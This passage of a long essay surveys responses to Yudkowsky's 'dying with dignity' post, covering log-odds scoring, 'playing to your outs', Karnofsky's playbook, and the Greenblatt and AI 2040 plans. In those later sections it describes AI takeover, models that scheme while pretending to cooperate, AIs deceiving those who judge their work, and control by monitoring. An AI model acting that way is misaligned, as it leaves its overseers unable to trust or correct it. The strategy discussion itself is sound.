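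A pessimist can consistently say that the opportunities *might* come, as long as they think it unlikely. Much of the small chance of survival they give humanity may then lie in the futures where the opportunities do come, and early doublings matter a great deal in those futures. This seems the best defense of Yudkowsky's reply, and it fits his hope that people who had prepared would benefit from a positive surprise. But it depends on giving most weight to the unlikely futures where survival is really possible, and averaging bits doesn't do that in the example of projects X and Y.

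The commenter thought the measure worked well as a heuristic for improving a plan step by step. WalkSAT, an algorithm for problems with many constraints, changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of broken constraints, although only a solution that breaks none is useful. Researchers who train AI systems to play games sometimes reward them for clearing a level or picking up a key, although the aim is to finish the game. In both cases, an intermediate score guides the search when the final goal is too distant to do so.

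Yudkowsky then drew a distinction missing from the post. "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities," he wrote. In the short term, people pursue dignity, meaning log-odds gains that can build on one another, but only until humanity has left the flat bottom of the curve. The benefit is emotional, since an immediate reward can motivate someone to take the same actions a good long-term plan would require, provided the plan is correctly translated into short-term rewards. One reader found this so clarifying that they thought it belonged in the post.

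It concedes most of the objection. If probability is the real goal, bits are a stand-in for it, and when the two favor different projects, people should choose the one that raises the probability of survival more. The post's readers couldn't have known this, because the post defines dignity by the log-odds and doesn't explain when to set them aside.

### Agreeing about progress without agreeing about doom

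Christiano, who rejected most of Yudkowsky's forecast, liked the measure for reasons that don't depend on betting. He tentatively thought it gave people a better intuition for how large an effect is. He also thought people with very different views of the danger could agree more easily on whether some work was worth one bit than on whether it halved the risk.

Christiano imagined that somebody finds a practical way to make sense of the alien knowledge an AI model has about the world, and that the method suggests other large theoretical problems are easier than people had thought. He supposed that he initially put the risk of doom at 20 percent and Yudkowsky put it at 99. After this great research success, his own estimate might drop to 10 percent and Yudkowsky's to 98. Christiano's estimate would have halved while Yudkowsky's would have fallen by about a hundredth, so they would seem to disagree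 badly about what the research achieved.

Christiano and Yudkowsky nearly agree when the gain is measured in bits. Christiano's odds of survival rise from 4:1 to 9:1, a gain of 1.17 bits, and Yudkowsky's rise from 1:99 to 2:98, a gain of 1.01 bits. Christiano thought that how much a piece of work helps and how doomed humanity is anyway were separate issues. He thought log-odds mostly captured the first, and that the real disagreement was about the second.

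Another reader couldn't see what log-odds added, since nobody's estimates of survival were rigorous enough for mathematics. A commenter replied with an example of two people trying to open a combination lock in the dark. They don't know how many dials it has, but they learn that the first digit is 3. Each dial has ten digits, so this is worth log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, towards opening the lock. One person thinks there are three dials, which leaves 6.64 bits to go, and the other thinks there are ten, which leaves almost 30. They agree on how much progress they have made, though one expects to finish soon and the other has little hope.

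The commenter thought the same could be true of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Pessimists and optimists might agree that it is useful not to have to specify an AI's rewards by hand, even if the pessimists still expect the AI to kill everyone for other reasons. Someone else offered a version without logarithms, in which plane crash survivors must swim west to reach land. They can agree on how far they have swum even if they disagree about whether the shore is a few miles away or a thousand.

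Another commenter gave a simple model in which research really would add a constant number of bits. Suppose that humanity solves alignment if the quality of its research exceeds some threshold T. Nobody knows exactly how good the research will be, but its quality follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution) with mean m and spread s. Then the log-odds of success, in bits, are

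L = (m − T) / (s × ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. More research raises m. Each extra unit adds 1/(s × ln 2) bits, and T doesn't appear in that expression. The pessimist thinks T is very high and the optimist thinks it is low, but as long as they agree about s and about how far the work raises m, they credit it with the same number of bits.

The agreement depends on the shape of the distribution. If quality followed a normal distribution instead, raising the mean by one standard deviation would give someone who started at even odds about 2.4 bits. Someone who started three standard deviations below the threshold, with a 0.13 percent chance of success, would get about 4.1 bits. With much heavier tails, the second person would get fewer bits than the first. Nobody knows which shape fits alignment research, so the model shows that a constant gain is possible, but not that it's likely.

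More generally, Howes noted that log-odds are only one of many ways to stretch the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, and that people seem to choose them mostly for mathematical convenience. He wanted a scale of extinction risk on which each step down would be worth the same amount of money or effort, but he wasn't sure that log-odds provided one, or that it was wise to look for one.

In his example, one intervention halves the risk of extinction from 50 to 25 percent, and another halves it from 1 to 0.5 percent. If survival has a single fixed value, the first intervention is worth 50 times as much as the second. But if these are yearly risks that continue indefinitely, the first adds two years to humanity's expected future and the second adds 100, so the second is worth 50 times as much. In bits, the first is worth 1.58 and the second 1.01, a ratio that matches neither answer.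 The value of a bit therefore depends on what people are trying to survive and what happens afterwards.

Christiano's defence is also limited because alignment researchers often disagree about whether a line of work is progress at all. The swimmers, by contrast, know that land lies to the west, and a correct digit on a lock stays correct however many dials there are. When Yudkowsky dismissed Christiano's own proposals, he was disagreeing about both how many bits they are worth and how doomed humanity is. The measure helps to separate these disagreements but doesn't resolve them.

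### How it compares with Bostrom's rule

Years before the post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb he named maxipok. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky's advice would ever lead to different actions than maxipok and, if not, why he had used logarithms.

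One defender replied that maximizing dignity is Bostrom's rule plus three of the post's claims: the odds start very low, most hopeful-looking plans are fake, and smaller efforts could still help a surprising real plan succeed. These are claims about the world, and someone following Bostrom's rule could accept all three without using a logarithm. Another defender said that maximizing dignity means trying to maximize the probability that humanity survives and flourishes, reframed to guard against wishful thinking.

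Yudkowsky's formula mentions only survival, but Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. An AI that kept people alive forever in miserable captivity would cause a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, even though the outcome would be a success on a literal reading of the formula. Yudkowsky plainly didn't want such a future, so the sensible reading of the measure is the log-odds of avoiding existential catastrophe in Bostrom's broader sense.

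MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that Bostrom's rule relies on treating every future as either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible. They think people can also affect the long-term future in other ways, such as by influencing which values and institutions become locked in. *Against Maxipok*, a summary from Forethought, the research organisation that published their article, gives the example of a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero but make every future civilisation 5 percent less valuable through permanent authoritarian control. Bostrom's rule favours creating this government, but doing so would lower expected value, since a certain 95 percent of the value is worth less than a 99 percent chance of all of it.

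Log-odds would make this error worse. Raising the probability of survival from 99 to 100 percent is a gain of infinitely many bits, so no loss of freedom or happiness could outweigh it. The objection is much weaker when survival is very unlikely. If the same government would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, it would still be worth having despite the 5 percent loss, because the expected value of the future would be 1.9 times its previous value.

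## Other ways to face long odds

A person can agree that humanity's odds of survival are terrible, and want to raise them, without wanting to call it dying with dignity. Some critics, including Holden Karnofsky, deny that failure is nearly certain. Others accept the forecast, at least for the sake of argument, and object only to the advice about what to aim for. They think people would work harder and find better plans if they kept trying to win.

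### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish took his alternative from Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which players draw from decks they have built. A player who is slightly behind can limit the damage and hope to recover, but one who is far behind will almost always lose that way. That player should instead work out which unlikely draws, called "outs", would still win the game, and plan for one of them.

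Suppose a card player will lose unless the next draw is one of two copies of Fireball, a card that damages the opponent directly and would win the game at once. With 40 cards left in the deck, the chance of drawing one is 5 percent. The player should save the resources needed to use Fireball instead of using them on defences that would only help in a longer game. This doesn't make the other 95 percent of cases any worse, because the player loses those anyway.

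In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish recognised that people facing AI can't just wait for a particular card. He expected them to spend most of their time looking for outs, such as alignment strategies that might work, extremely talented researchers, or policies that would gain time and make AI developers race less. He thought someone who had found none should keep looking rather than adopt the nearest available scheme and try to make it work.

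Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a better name. When he searched the web for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill patients ending their own lives. That suggested accepting death, whereas he pictured a card player as careful and engaged. He also wanted to keep hoping. Yudkowsky had told people not to invest their emotions in survival, but Ladish found that thinking about a glorious future got him out of bed, and he believed he could do this without forgetting the odds. In the comments he said he was very confident that the dignity framing was bad for him, but much less sure that his own would suit people in general.

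### Whether anyone knows the outs

The player waiting for Fireball comes very close to what Yudkowsky warned against, picking an unlikely event and acting as though it will happen. This is sound in the game because the player built the deck and can count the cards. Several commenters objected that nobody understands AI this well. One suggested that readers imagine somebody screaming at them that they would never know all their outs, until they felt it in their bones. Otherwise, the commenter warned, they would play to the outs they happened to think of and might ruin other outs without noticing.

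Another problem is that the position may be less desperate than it looks, which is itself an out. If there is a 20 percent chance that the opponent can't win next turn, and a sound defence would then win half the time, defending wins 10 percent of games, twice as many as staking everything on Fireball. The commenter who raised this problem thought that until people understood the game much better, the advice amounted to learning more about it, and that the slogan should be dropped.

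Ladish had anticipated part of this. He expected any successful plan to need several things to go right, and he thought it legitimate to work on one of them even if the others looked unlikely. If survival requires both a workable method of alignment and a government willing to enforce a delay, a researcher can work on the method without pretending that the delay will come. The work is necessary in every world where humanity survives, so it doesn't rest on a comforting assumption. But it only helps if the researcher is right about what survival requires, and the commenters thought nobody had that kind of knowledge.

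Ladish wants people to identify a specific lucky event, or "out", and play to it, while Yudkowsky prefers general preparation for surprises that nobody can name. One commenter compared general preparation to tidying up a computer program when you don't know where the bugs are. The commenter added that Ladish's approach would make a lot of sense if people actually had outs and knew how to play to them.

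Ladish admitted that he didn't know of any outs either. He was working on things that an out might require, and hoping that somebody would come up with a good one. Until somebody believes they have found an out, the two approaches recommend much the same work, as he had claimed. After that, Ladish advises planning around it, while Yudkowsky advises assuming that it is probably much less promising than it looks and continuing to prepare for other surprises.

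### The worry about reckless acts

In a game of Magic, any win is better than any loss, so a player should make any sacrifice for a chance to win. One commenter pointed out that life isn't like this. A drastic measure that added two percentage points to humanity's chance of survival might justify a lot of suffering, but one that added 0.02 points might not. A person whose only goal is to win if possible has no reason to distinguish between the two measures.

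Ladish answered that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, for the reasons Yudkowsky had given, and that playing to your outs doesn't justify carrying out bad plans. The same commenter replied that even if most such plans are unlikely to work, a crazy one might still have the best chance when every plan's chance is tiny.

Another person worried that a few people who turned to dangerous plans could outweigh many who turned to good ones, because it is much easier to invent a plan that does huge damage than one that solves alignment. Someone who saw buying time as the only remaining option could find a very harmful way of doing it reasonable, and might not notice the mistake because they never asked whether other people had ideas they had missed. Someone replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo. That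 example isn't very reassuring, because the sect killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Ladish was frustrated that readers expected a warning. He compared it to telling people to stand up to bullies and having to add that they shouldn't murder anyone. He agreed that "dignity" was the better word for discouraging unethical acts, but he thought the shortage of people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than dangerous plans. He may be right, but people who have no good plans are also the most likely to mistake a bad one for an out.

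Even harmless outs could interfere with each other. One reader imagined a hundred people with no shared leadership, all playing to different outs and often working against each other. A card player doesn't face this problem because they have only one hand to manage.

### Refusing to lower the goal

AI_WAIFU, the commenter who had rejected Yudkowsky's post with an expletive, wrote about motivation rather than the odds. AI_WAIFU wanted a good future (a "catgirl volcano lair") and didn't expect to fight nearly as hard for dignity. If humanity did survive, AI_WAIFU also didn't want to remember having settled for less. AI_WAIFU thought the post would probably push other readers into useless despair instead of the steady work Yudkowsky had in mind.

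Vaniver answered with the example of someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because the benefits would be immense. As the evidence against time travel mounts, the person can't bear to give up, and so keeps making plans that only make sense if time travel is possible. If they settled for inventing a flying car, they could plan for the real world again. The example is a fair warning that refusing to lower a goal can distort one's judgement. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a flying car is worth having for its own sake, while dignity points, as Yudkowsky later explained them, are only a short-term guide towards a better chance of survival.

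Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a fuller case in a 2022 post. He also assumed that humanity would probably fail, and asked what people should do given that. He imagined a man whose mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault. Someone advises the man not to get his hopes up about opening the door, and to look for "dignified" plans, which would work if the builders had installed it badly. Turner thought the man should look for a way to get his mother out, while remembering that he would probably fail. He argued that this would also make the man more likely to find the dignified plans.

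Turner's reason was that people who only have to try can satisfy themselves too easily. He quoted an older essay in which Yudkowsky himself had pointed out that someone who wants to *try* to make a million dollars can buy a lottery ticket and truthfully say they tried. Turner thought the older advice was healthier, though he wasn't accusing Yudkowsky of contradicting himself.

Yudkowsky's definition partly avoids this objection, because a lottery ticket would earn almost no dignity points. But he also gave humanity some credit for a failed attempt to detect a dangerous AI, so a reader could easily conclude that effort is what counts.

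Turner also argued against retreating into private life. If only ten years were left, some people might want to spend them with family and friends and work at whatever job they liked. He said he would feel like a cornered animal, and that if everyone went home, nobody would be left to make use of a positive surprise. He noted that many different goals share the same best first steps, such as gathering resources, building strength and developing abilities, so a good plan looks much the same whether the world is hopeful or probably doomed.

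His own plan included better training for new alignment researchers, more people learning to manage research groups, and cash prizes for useful ideas. He even wanted the community to try to improve on the childcare and healthcare around it. He suggested listing the possible positive surprises by probability, finding out what each would require, and training researchers accordingly. This draws on both Ladish and Yudkowsky, since he would identify the lucky events but spread the preparation across many of them.

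Turner thought newcomers deserved better than Yudkowsky's reply that he had no advice. He would tell them that the situation was bleak and that each of them had a low chance of saving the world. If they still wanted to help, they should master deep learning (the method behind today's AI systems), practise reasoning well, and perhaps see whether Chris Olah could use some help. He wrote that a great theoretical breakthrough might come one day, and that it would be undignified not to have enough people to develop it.

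### Changing your psychology, your beliefs or your goals

One short online summary of Yudkowsky's post describes the problem as psychological. People who care about survival but think nothing they do has a decent chance of achieving it often do nothing, even when some actions would help more than others. According to the summary, they can respond in three ways. They can change their psychology so that long odds no longer stop them from acting, change their beliefs and decide that something they do will make survival likely, or change their goal from survival to improving its log-odds, as Yudkowsky proposed.

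Its author thought the first would be ideal but, judging from history, very hard. That leaves beliefs and goals, and changing either is risky because it may alter which action seems best. The author argues for changing the goal because beliefs are connected. Someone who decides that survival is likely will have to explain why, perhaps by supposing that companies are careful or that alignment is easy, and will then make worse predictions about both. Changing the goal doesn't require changing any beliefs. Soldiers in a hopeless battle do something similar when they resolve to fight to the last breath without persuading themselves that a miracle will save them.

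This is a good argument against false hope, but a changed goal can also mislead people, as averaging bits does when they choose between projects X and Y. The summary itself compares the new goal to trying to try, the habit Turner warned against, and claims only that the new goal does less harm than a false belief.

The argument also doesn't apply to what Ladish and Turner recommended. They wanted people to keep the original goal and the grim forecast but feel differently about them, which is the option the summary sets aside as too hard. Turner said that feelings are not beliefs, so a person can feel strong and energetic without expecting to win.

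A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum described being at peace while contemplating doom, without pushing it out of mind or redefining success, and credited this to meditation. The writer compared the situation to video games that get harder until the player dies, which people still play hard even though nobody can win. One reader replied that fury at those who endanger his children motivated him better than calm would, though he admitted that outrage can distort people's reasoning and provoke violence.

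Bensinger thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and he advised people to use whichever attitude worked for them. That is sensible advice for an individual, but it is less useful to someone writing for thousands of readers, who has to guess how the message will affect most of them.

### What research on frightening messages can add

People in these exchanges had only anecdotes as evidence. Ladish said a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their motivation. But another reader said the thought that they, their family and any future children would soon die might motivate them more than their well-paid job did.

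Psychologists study fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. Such a message might work better if people believe that the recommended action will reduce the danger (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy). Yudkowsky's post describes an extreme threat and leaves readers with almost no response efficacy, since he writes that even a successful project will take the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". Dignity points are partly an attempt to restore readers' belief that their actions can help.

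Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons from experiments with 19,736 participants. Each compared the intentions or behavior of people who received a fear appeal with those of people who received a weaker one, a message that wasn't a fear appeal, or nothing. Fear appeals had a stronger effect when they included information that the recommended action works, such as a statement that vaccination is the most effective protection against tetanus. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no detectable difference.

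This result favours the critics, but another from the same analysis is less helpful to them. Some messages cast doubt on the recommended action, for example by claiming that breast self-examinations were less effective at detecting cancer. These are the closest the analysis comes to a hopeless message, and Bigsby and Albarracín didn't find that such doubts changed the effect of fear appeals. The analysis therefore gives clearer support for telling people what works than for the idea that discouraging them does harm.

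*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) gives more reason to worry about discouragement. It found that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when paired with messages that strongly conveyed that people could act effectively against the threat. When the messages conveyed this only weakly, strong fear appeals produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the subject or reacting against the message. This fits AI_WAIFU's prediction that many readers would respond to the post with something other than useful work.

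Researchers disagree about how much the success of fear appeals depends on efficacy. An encyclopedia entry, *Appeals* (2022), concludes that fear appeals work only when people believe they can deal with the threat. The results of the earlier meta-analyses that Bigsby and Albarracín reviewed vary widely. They report effects as differences between groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large. In one, combining a severe threat with response-efficacy information had an extra effect of about 0.09, which wasn't statistically significant. In another, interventions that raised both kinds of efficacy belief had an effect of 0.98, but this came from only seven comparisons, and not all the interventions were fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, researchers generally accept that it helps to tell people how they can face a threat,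 but dispute whether frightening them works.

Much of this evidence concerns intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

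Findings about vaccination may not apply well to alignment research. Alignment research takes years rather than an afternoon, and while a vaccine protects the person who gets it, one researcher's work will probably make little difference to whether that researcher survives. Many of Yudkowsky's readers had also thought about the danger for a long time, whereas a typical experiment measures how people respond to a single message. Most importantly, a health campaign can truthfully say that vaccines work. If Yudkowsky was right in 2022, nobody could truthfully say that of any approach to alignment, so a more motivating message would have been false.

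None of these studies compared two names for the same effort, so they are less useful for choosing between "dignity" and "outs" than for assessing Turner's narrower complaint that frightened newcomers were getting no advice. They give that complaint some support. Turner could honestly tell newcomers which skills might matter if a breakthrough came, without promising that one would.

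## The case for harm-reduction plans

Ladish and Turner accepted Yudkowsky's forecast for the sake of argument, but Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, rejected it. In 2023 he argued that humanity could have "success without dignity", meaning it could handle AI badly and still avoid a takeover, in which AI systems permanently seize control from people. He put the chance of avoiding a takeover above 10 percent even if the field working on the danger barely grew and nobody in it made a surprising discovery.

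He didn't mean this to reassure anyone. But the logistic success curve is about 90 times as steep at 10 percent as at 0.1 percent. If Karnofsky is right, people don't need a special way of keeping score to see that ordinary work on the problem is worth doing.

### Why luck might be enough

Karnofsky divided the problem in two. The first part is to build AI that is roughly as capable as people and also safe. He thought this might be easy or very hard, depending on facts that nobody knew yet. A model that has read a vast amount of human writing may already have a concept like "do what my supervisor is hoping for", and a little more training might be enough to make it act on that concept. It may also have the concept of fooling its supervisor, but that might be too hard for a merely human-level AI if anyone was checking.

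He thought the AI of 2023 looked fairly promising in this respect, because developers trained it mostly to predict text and only lightly on whether people approved of its results. Heavy training on the results of long tasks worried him more, since an AI can score well by deceiving whoever judges those results. He guessed that developers would move toward this kind of training, and they have.

The second problem is stopping anyone else from deploying a dangerous system. Karnofsky hoped that safe human-level AIs would do much of this work by researching alignment, finding security holes and gathering evidence of danger. They wouldn't have to keep up with research on more powerful AI for long. One alignment method that was easy to apply and worked on far more capable systems, or one demonstration frightening enough to make governments act, might change the course of events. If safe AIs greatly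 outnumbered dangerous ones at the start, they might also keep that advantage.

He considered three reasons this might be hopeless. AI might go from human level to far beyond it too quickly for anyone to use the safe systems. AIs with human-level ability might nearly always have ambitious goals of their own. And a few dangerous AIs might be able to cause a catastrophe however outnumbered they were. He found each reason plausible but none more likely than not.

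This is less comforting than it sounds. If each of the three claims had a 40 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one was true. The remaining 22 percent chance that none was true is higher than Karnofsky claimed. His argument is strong enough to cast doubt on near-certain failure, which is all he needed it to do.

Karnofsky also argued from experience that successful human projects, including the eradication of smallpox, tend to look messy up close. He expected the response to AI to be messy too, with standards that companies could game and reckless people inside even the best laboratories. Imperfect measures can still help, as a bed net with holes may still keep someone from getting malaria. Yudkowsky would reply that a superintelligence looks for the holes, and Karnofsky admitted that his picture lacked this kind of security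 mindset. It relies on imperfect safeguards holding against human-level AI long enough to produce better ones, and the comparison to a bed net fails if they don't hold.

### A playbook instead of a plan

In a later post, Karnofsky explained why he preferred to talk about a playbook. Someone who wants to start a company needs a plan, because the company won't exist unless they do several specific things. He thought AI was different. Humanity might survive without doing anything in particular, and several kinds of work could each improve its chances even if people neglected the others. He listed four:

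- **Alignment research.** Modest progress might be enough if the first human-level systems turn out to be fairly easy to align.
- **Standards and monitoring.** Companies could promise not to deploy or enlarge systems that failed certain tests. Even a vague, voluntary promise would make carelessness more embarrassing, and governments might later copy the standard and enforce it.
- **A careful and successful AI company.** It could pay for safety research, set an example for its rivals and use any lead it gained to study the dangers.
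- **Information security.** If stealing a powerful AI took months instead of days, the original developer would have that much longer to use it for safety work.

The difference between a plan and a playbook greatly affects the odds. If three independent steps each have a 10 percent chance of success, humanity's chance of survival is 0.1 percent if it needs all three and 27 percent if any one is enough. These figures are only illustrative, and Karnofsky didn't claim that one success would guarantee survival. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about which model is better. Yudkowsky thinks a plan fails if any necessary part fails, while Karnofsky thinks one big success can make up for failures elsewhere.

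He called helping an AI company the trickiest item on the list, because such companies can do almost unlimited harm and an outsider can't easily tell whether their leaders deserve trust. He also disclosed a conflict of interest, since his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He responded to the charge that people who join these companies become part of the problem. Most of those pushing AI forward, he argued, don't believe in the danger and won't stop just because worried people stay away, so worried people should ask whether joining helps on balance. This is reasonable if those who join speed up development only a little, but that may be hard at a company that has to stay near the frontier to have any influence.

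### Plans for developers in a hurry

A playbook doesn't cover what to do on a deadline. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asked what people would do if AI able to do the work of top researchers arrived within a few years. He assumed that governments wouldn't react in time to change the course of development, and that one or a few American projects would build the AI under military protection.

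His modest main aim was to ensure that the first AI to speed up alignment research significantly was not scheming, which means pursuing its own goals while pretending to cooperate. If developers could be confident of that, they could use the AI to help with harder problems later. He sorted the work into two layers, the first for measures without which he thought catastrophe would be very likely under any plan, and the second for work that would help but seemed less essential. The technical measures mostly let people watch what an AI does and how it reasons, and limit the damage if it misbehaves.

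One reader thought the plan too gloomy, and argued that if losing a single backup measure from the first layer really made catastrophe very likely, it was hard to see how the complete plan could be much safer. Another thought it left out the most dangerous moment, when a company catches its AI scheming but carries on because a rival is close behind. Yudkowsky had imagined much the same thing happening at DeepMind. This second reader also pointed out that the plan stopped at the first aligned system and didn't explain what would happen when other people copied or stole it.

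A third objected to assuming that the government would stay uninvolved. Officials sometimes change their minds quickly after a shock, as American officials did after the attacks of September 2001. A plan written only for companies leaves out the work that would make such a change more likely or more useful.

Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, also wrote a plan in 2025, for a hypothetical developer that takes the risk seriously but has competitors that may not. The developer could hand its safety research over to AIs trustworthy enough to replace its human researchers, help bring about a long coordinated pause, or give up its place in the race. The last two options show that a plan for an AI company doesn't have to assume the company will keep going whatever it finds.

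### Sorting plans by political will

Hobbhahn's critics were partly arguing about how much help to expect from governments. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) addresses this by describing a different plan for each level of political will. With less political will, people have less time for safety work before AI becomes too powerful to control.

| Greenblatt's plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
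|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Very little, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Practically none |

Under Plan C, the company spends its lead over its rivals on safety and then hands the work over to AIs it has made as trustworthy as it can in a few months. Greenblatt expected this to be rushed and untidy. Under Plan D, most of the company doesn't care much about safety, so the team tries to get as much useful research as possible out of the AIs before a similar handover. Plan E has nobody to carry it out, so the best remaining option is to try to create political will.

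Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. He still thought most effort should go into Plans C and D, after weighing how likely each situation was against how dangerous it would be. This makes sense if strong international cooperation is unlikely. A researcher can't bring about that cooperation alone, but a few more capable people inside a company might noticeably improve the outcome if it doesn't happen. This also explains why Greenblatt put so much emphasis on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

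On the pessimists' scale, cutting takeover risk from 75 to 7 percent is worth about 5.3 bits of dignity, since the odds of avoiding takeover rise from 1:3 to about 13:1. That is a large gain, but safety researchers couldn't achieve all of it by working harder. The two figures describe different worlds, and the biggest difference is that governments in the lower-risk world have agreed to slow down.

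A gain of 5.3 bits wouldn't satisfy someone who started from much worse odds either, since it would raise a 0.1 percent chance of survival to only 3.8 percent. A pessimist might expect an even smaller gain, because ten years of safety work adds few bits if alignment would take a century.

### The slowdown in *AI 2040*

In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors published a much more detailed version of the most ambitious option, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this year-by-year scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its earlier forecast *AI 2027*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Thomas Larsen, the lead author, as wanting the transition to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year.

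The two governments don't have to trust each other. They take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a contributor to the scenario, argues that this is feasible because only a few factories make the chips and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. The team thinks inspectors could account for all but 1 or 2 percent of the chips.

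Both countries then let AI become more capable at the same controlled rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as good as the best human experts. They don't assume these systems are aligned, so they keep them in guarded data centres and have AIs from other companies and countries watch them. They also put enormous numbers of these systems to work on alignment. Progress toward superintelligence resumes only when regulators are confident that this work has succeeded, which in the scenario happens around 2040.

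Alexander gives several reasons not to wait longer. Arms-control agreements tend not to last, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it. A government that hid a small share of its chips might train a decisive weapon in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and methods would eventually let people build dangerous AI on equipment too small to find. While AI development is paused, the world also remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers that AI might help prevent.

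The scenario compares this Plan A with four alternatives, which it labels differently than Greenblatt did in 2025. For instance, his Plan B was for the US government to secure a lead, while Plan B in *AI 2040* is a campaign to sabotage Chinese AI. Plan S, a shutdown of all frontier development, is new.

Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, estimated each plan's chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if somebody attempted the plan from early 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a Japanese consultancy's guide written with the help of AI, reports his figures and the range of the co-authors' guesses about which plan will happen. The bits in the table follow from Lifland's figures.

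| Plan in *AI 2040* | What happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Gain over Plan D | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verified slowdown with China | 72% | 2.9 bits | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China and spends its lead on safety | 50% | 1.6 bits | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 45% | 1.3 bits | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 40% | 1.0 bit | 10–20% |
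| D | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources on safety | 25% | none | 25–50% |

Lifland said he had little confidence in the exact numbers, only that Plan A was substantially better than B, C and D. He also thought a great future was only 42 percent likely under Plan A. Avoiding an AI takeover would not guarantee one, since humans could keep control of AI and still end up under a dictator who used it to hold power.

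The forecasters all consider a race the most likely outcome, but they disagree widely about how dangerous it would be. According to Hamamoto, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, gives humanity a 10 percent chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D, while Greenblatt gives it 55 percent. That is a gap of about 3.5 bits, more than Lifland thinks humanity would gain by switching from Plan D to Plan A. Under Plan A their estimates run only from 70 to 81 percent, a gap of less than one bit. People can therefore agree on what would be better even if they disagree about how bad the default is.

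These figures also show why someone who prefers Plan A might work on Plan D. Making Plan A one percentage point more likely, at the expense of Plan D, would add 0.47 points to humanity's overall chance of avoiding takeover. If Plan D is between 25 and 50 percent likely, a researcher could achieve about the same by making it one or two points safer. Which is easier depends on the person, and a machine learning engineer at an AI company may well have a better chance of making Plan D safer.

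Plan A was published even though its writers consider it unlikely. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Kokotajlo as saying that it is still good to recommend what would actually work, even to people who probably won't listen. Hobbhahn at first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, but then decided that this showed how hard the problem was and was not a reason to dismiss the plan. Greenblatt added that a partial or clumsy version would still help. This matters because a plan that needed every one of its steps would have the same weakness as Yudkowsky's four convenient assumptions.

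Alexander justified the plan by arguing that political change comes in crises and favours whoever already has a plausible plan. This is very close to Yudkowsky's advice to be ready for a positive surprise. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that sudden political will to slow AI down was, in Ladish's terms, one of humanity's likeliest outs, so somebody needed a plan good enough to use it. But the commenter didn't think Plan A was good enough, because it would let researchers keep publishing discoveries, one of which might make superintelligence possible on modest hardware.

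### Slowing down or shutting down

Many of the strongest objections to Plan A came from people who wanted to stop altogether. Its authors took them seriously, and one wrote in the same discussion that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Soares doubted that Plan A would work as written but thought that attempting it might convince world leaders to switch to Plan S.

Lifland preferred Plan A mainly because he expected any deal to weaken. He guessed that an international slowdown or pause had a 35 to 40 percent chance of collapsing or becoming largely ineffective within five years. If it collapsed after three years, a world that had followed Plan A would have used that time to get useful research out of better AIs, while one that had stopped would have gained three years but learned less about the systems it was about to build.

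The same estimate is a problem for Plan A. If the risk stayed constant, the deal would have roughly a 60 percent chance of failing within ten years, which is about how long the plan takes. Lifland answered that better AI might help keep the deal stable, for example by making cheating easier to detect, though he admitted it might also do the opposite.

One defender of a shutdown argued that Plan S was simpler than Plan A, because governments would only have to forbid new training until there was a very strong consensus that it was safe. Under Plan A, regulators would have to decide repeatedly whether a slightly more powerful system was safe enough, under pressure from companies that wanted to continue, and nobody knows how to write rules that reliably separate good safety arguments from bad ones. Another defender argued that the AIs wouldn't help enough to justify the risk, because they aren't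 good at the work that holds alignment research back.

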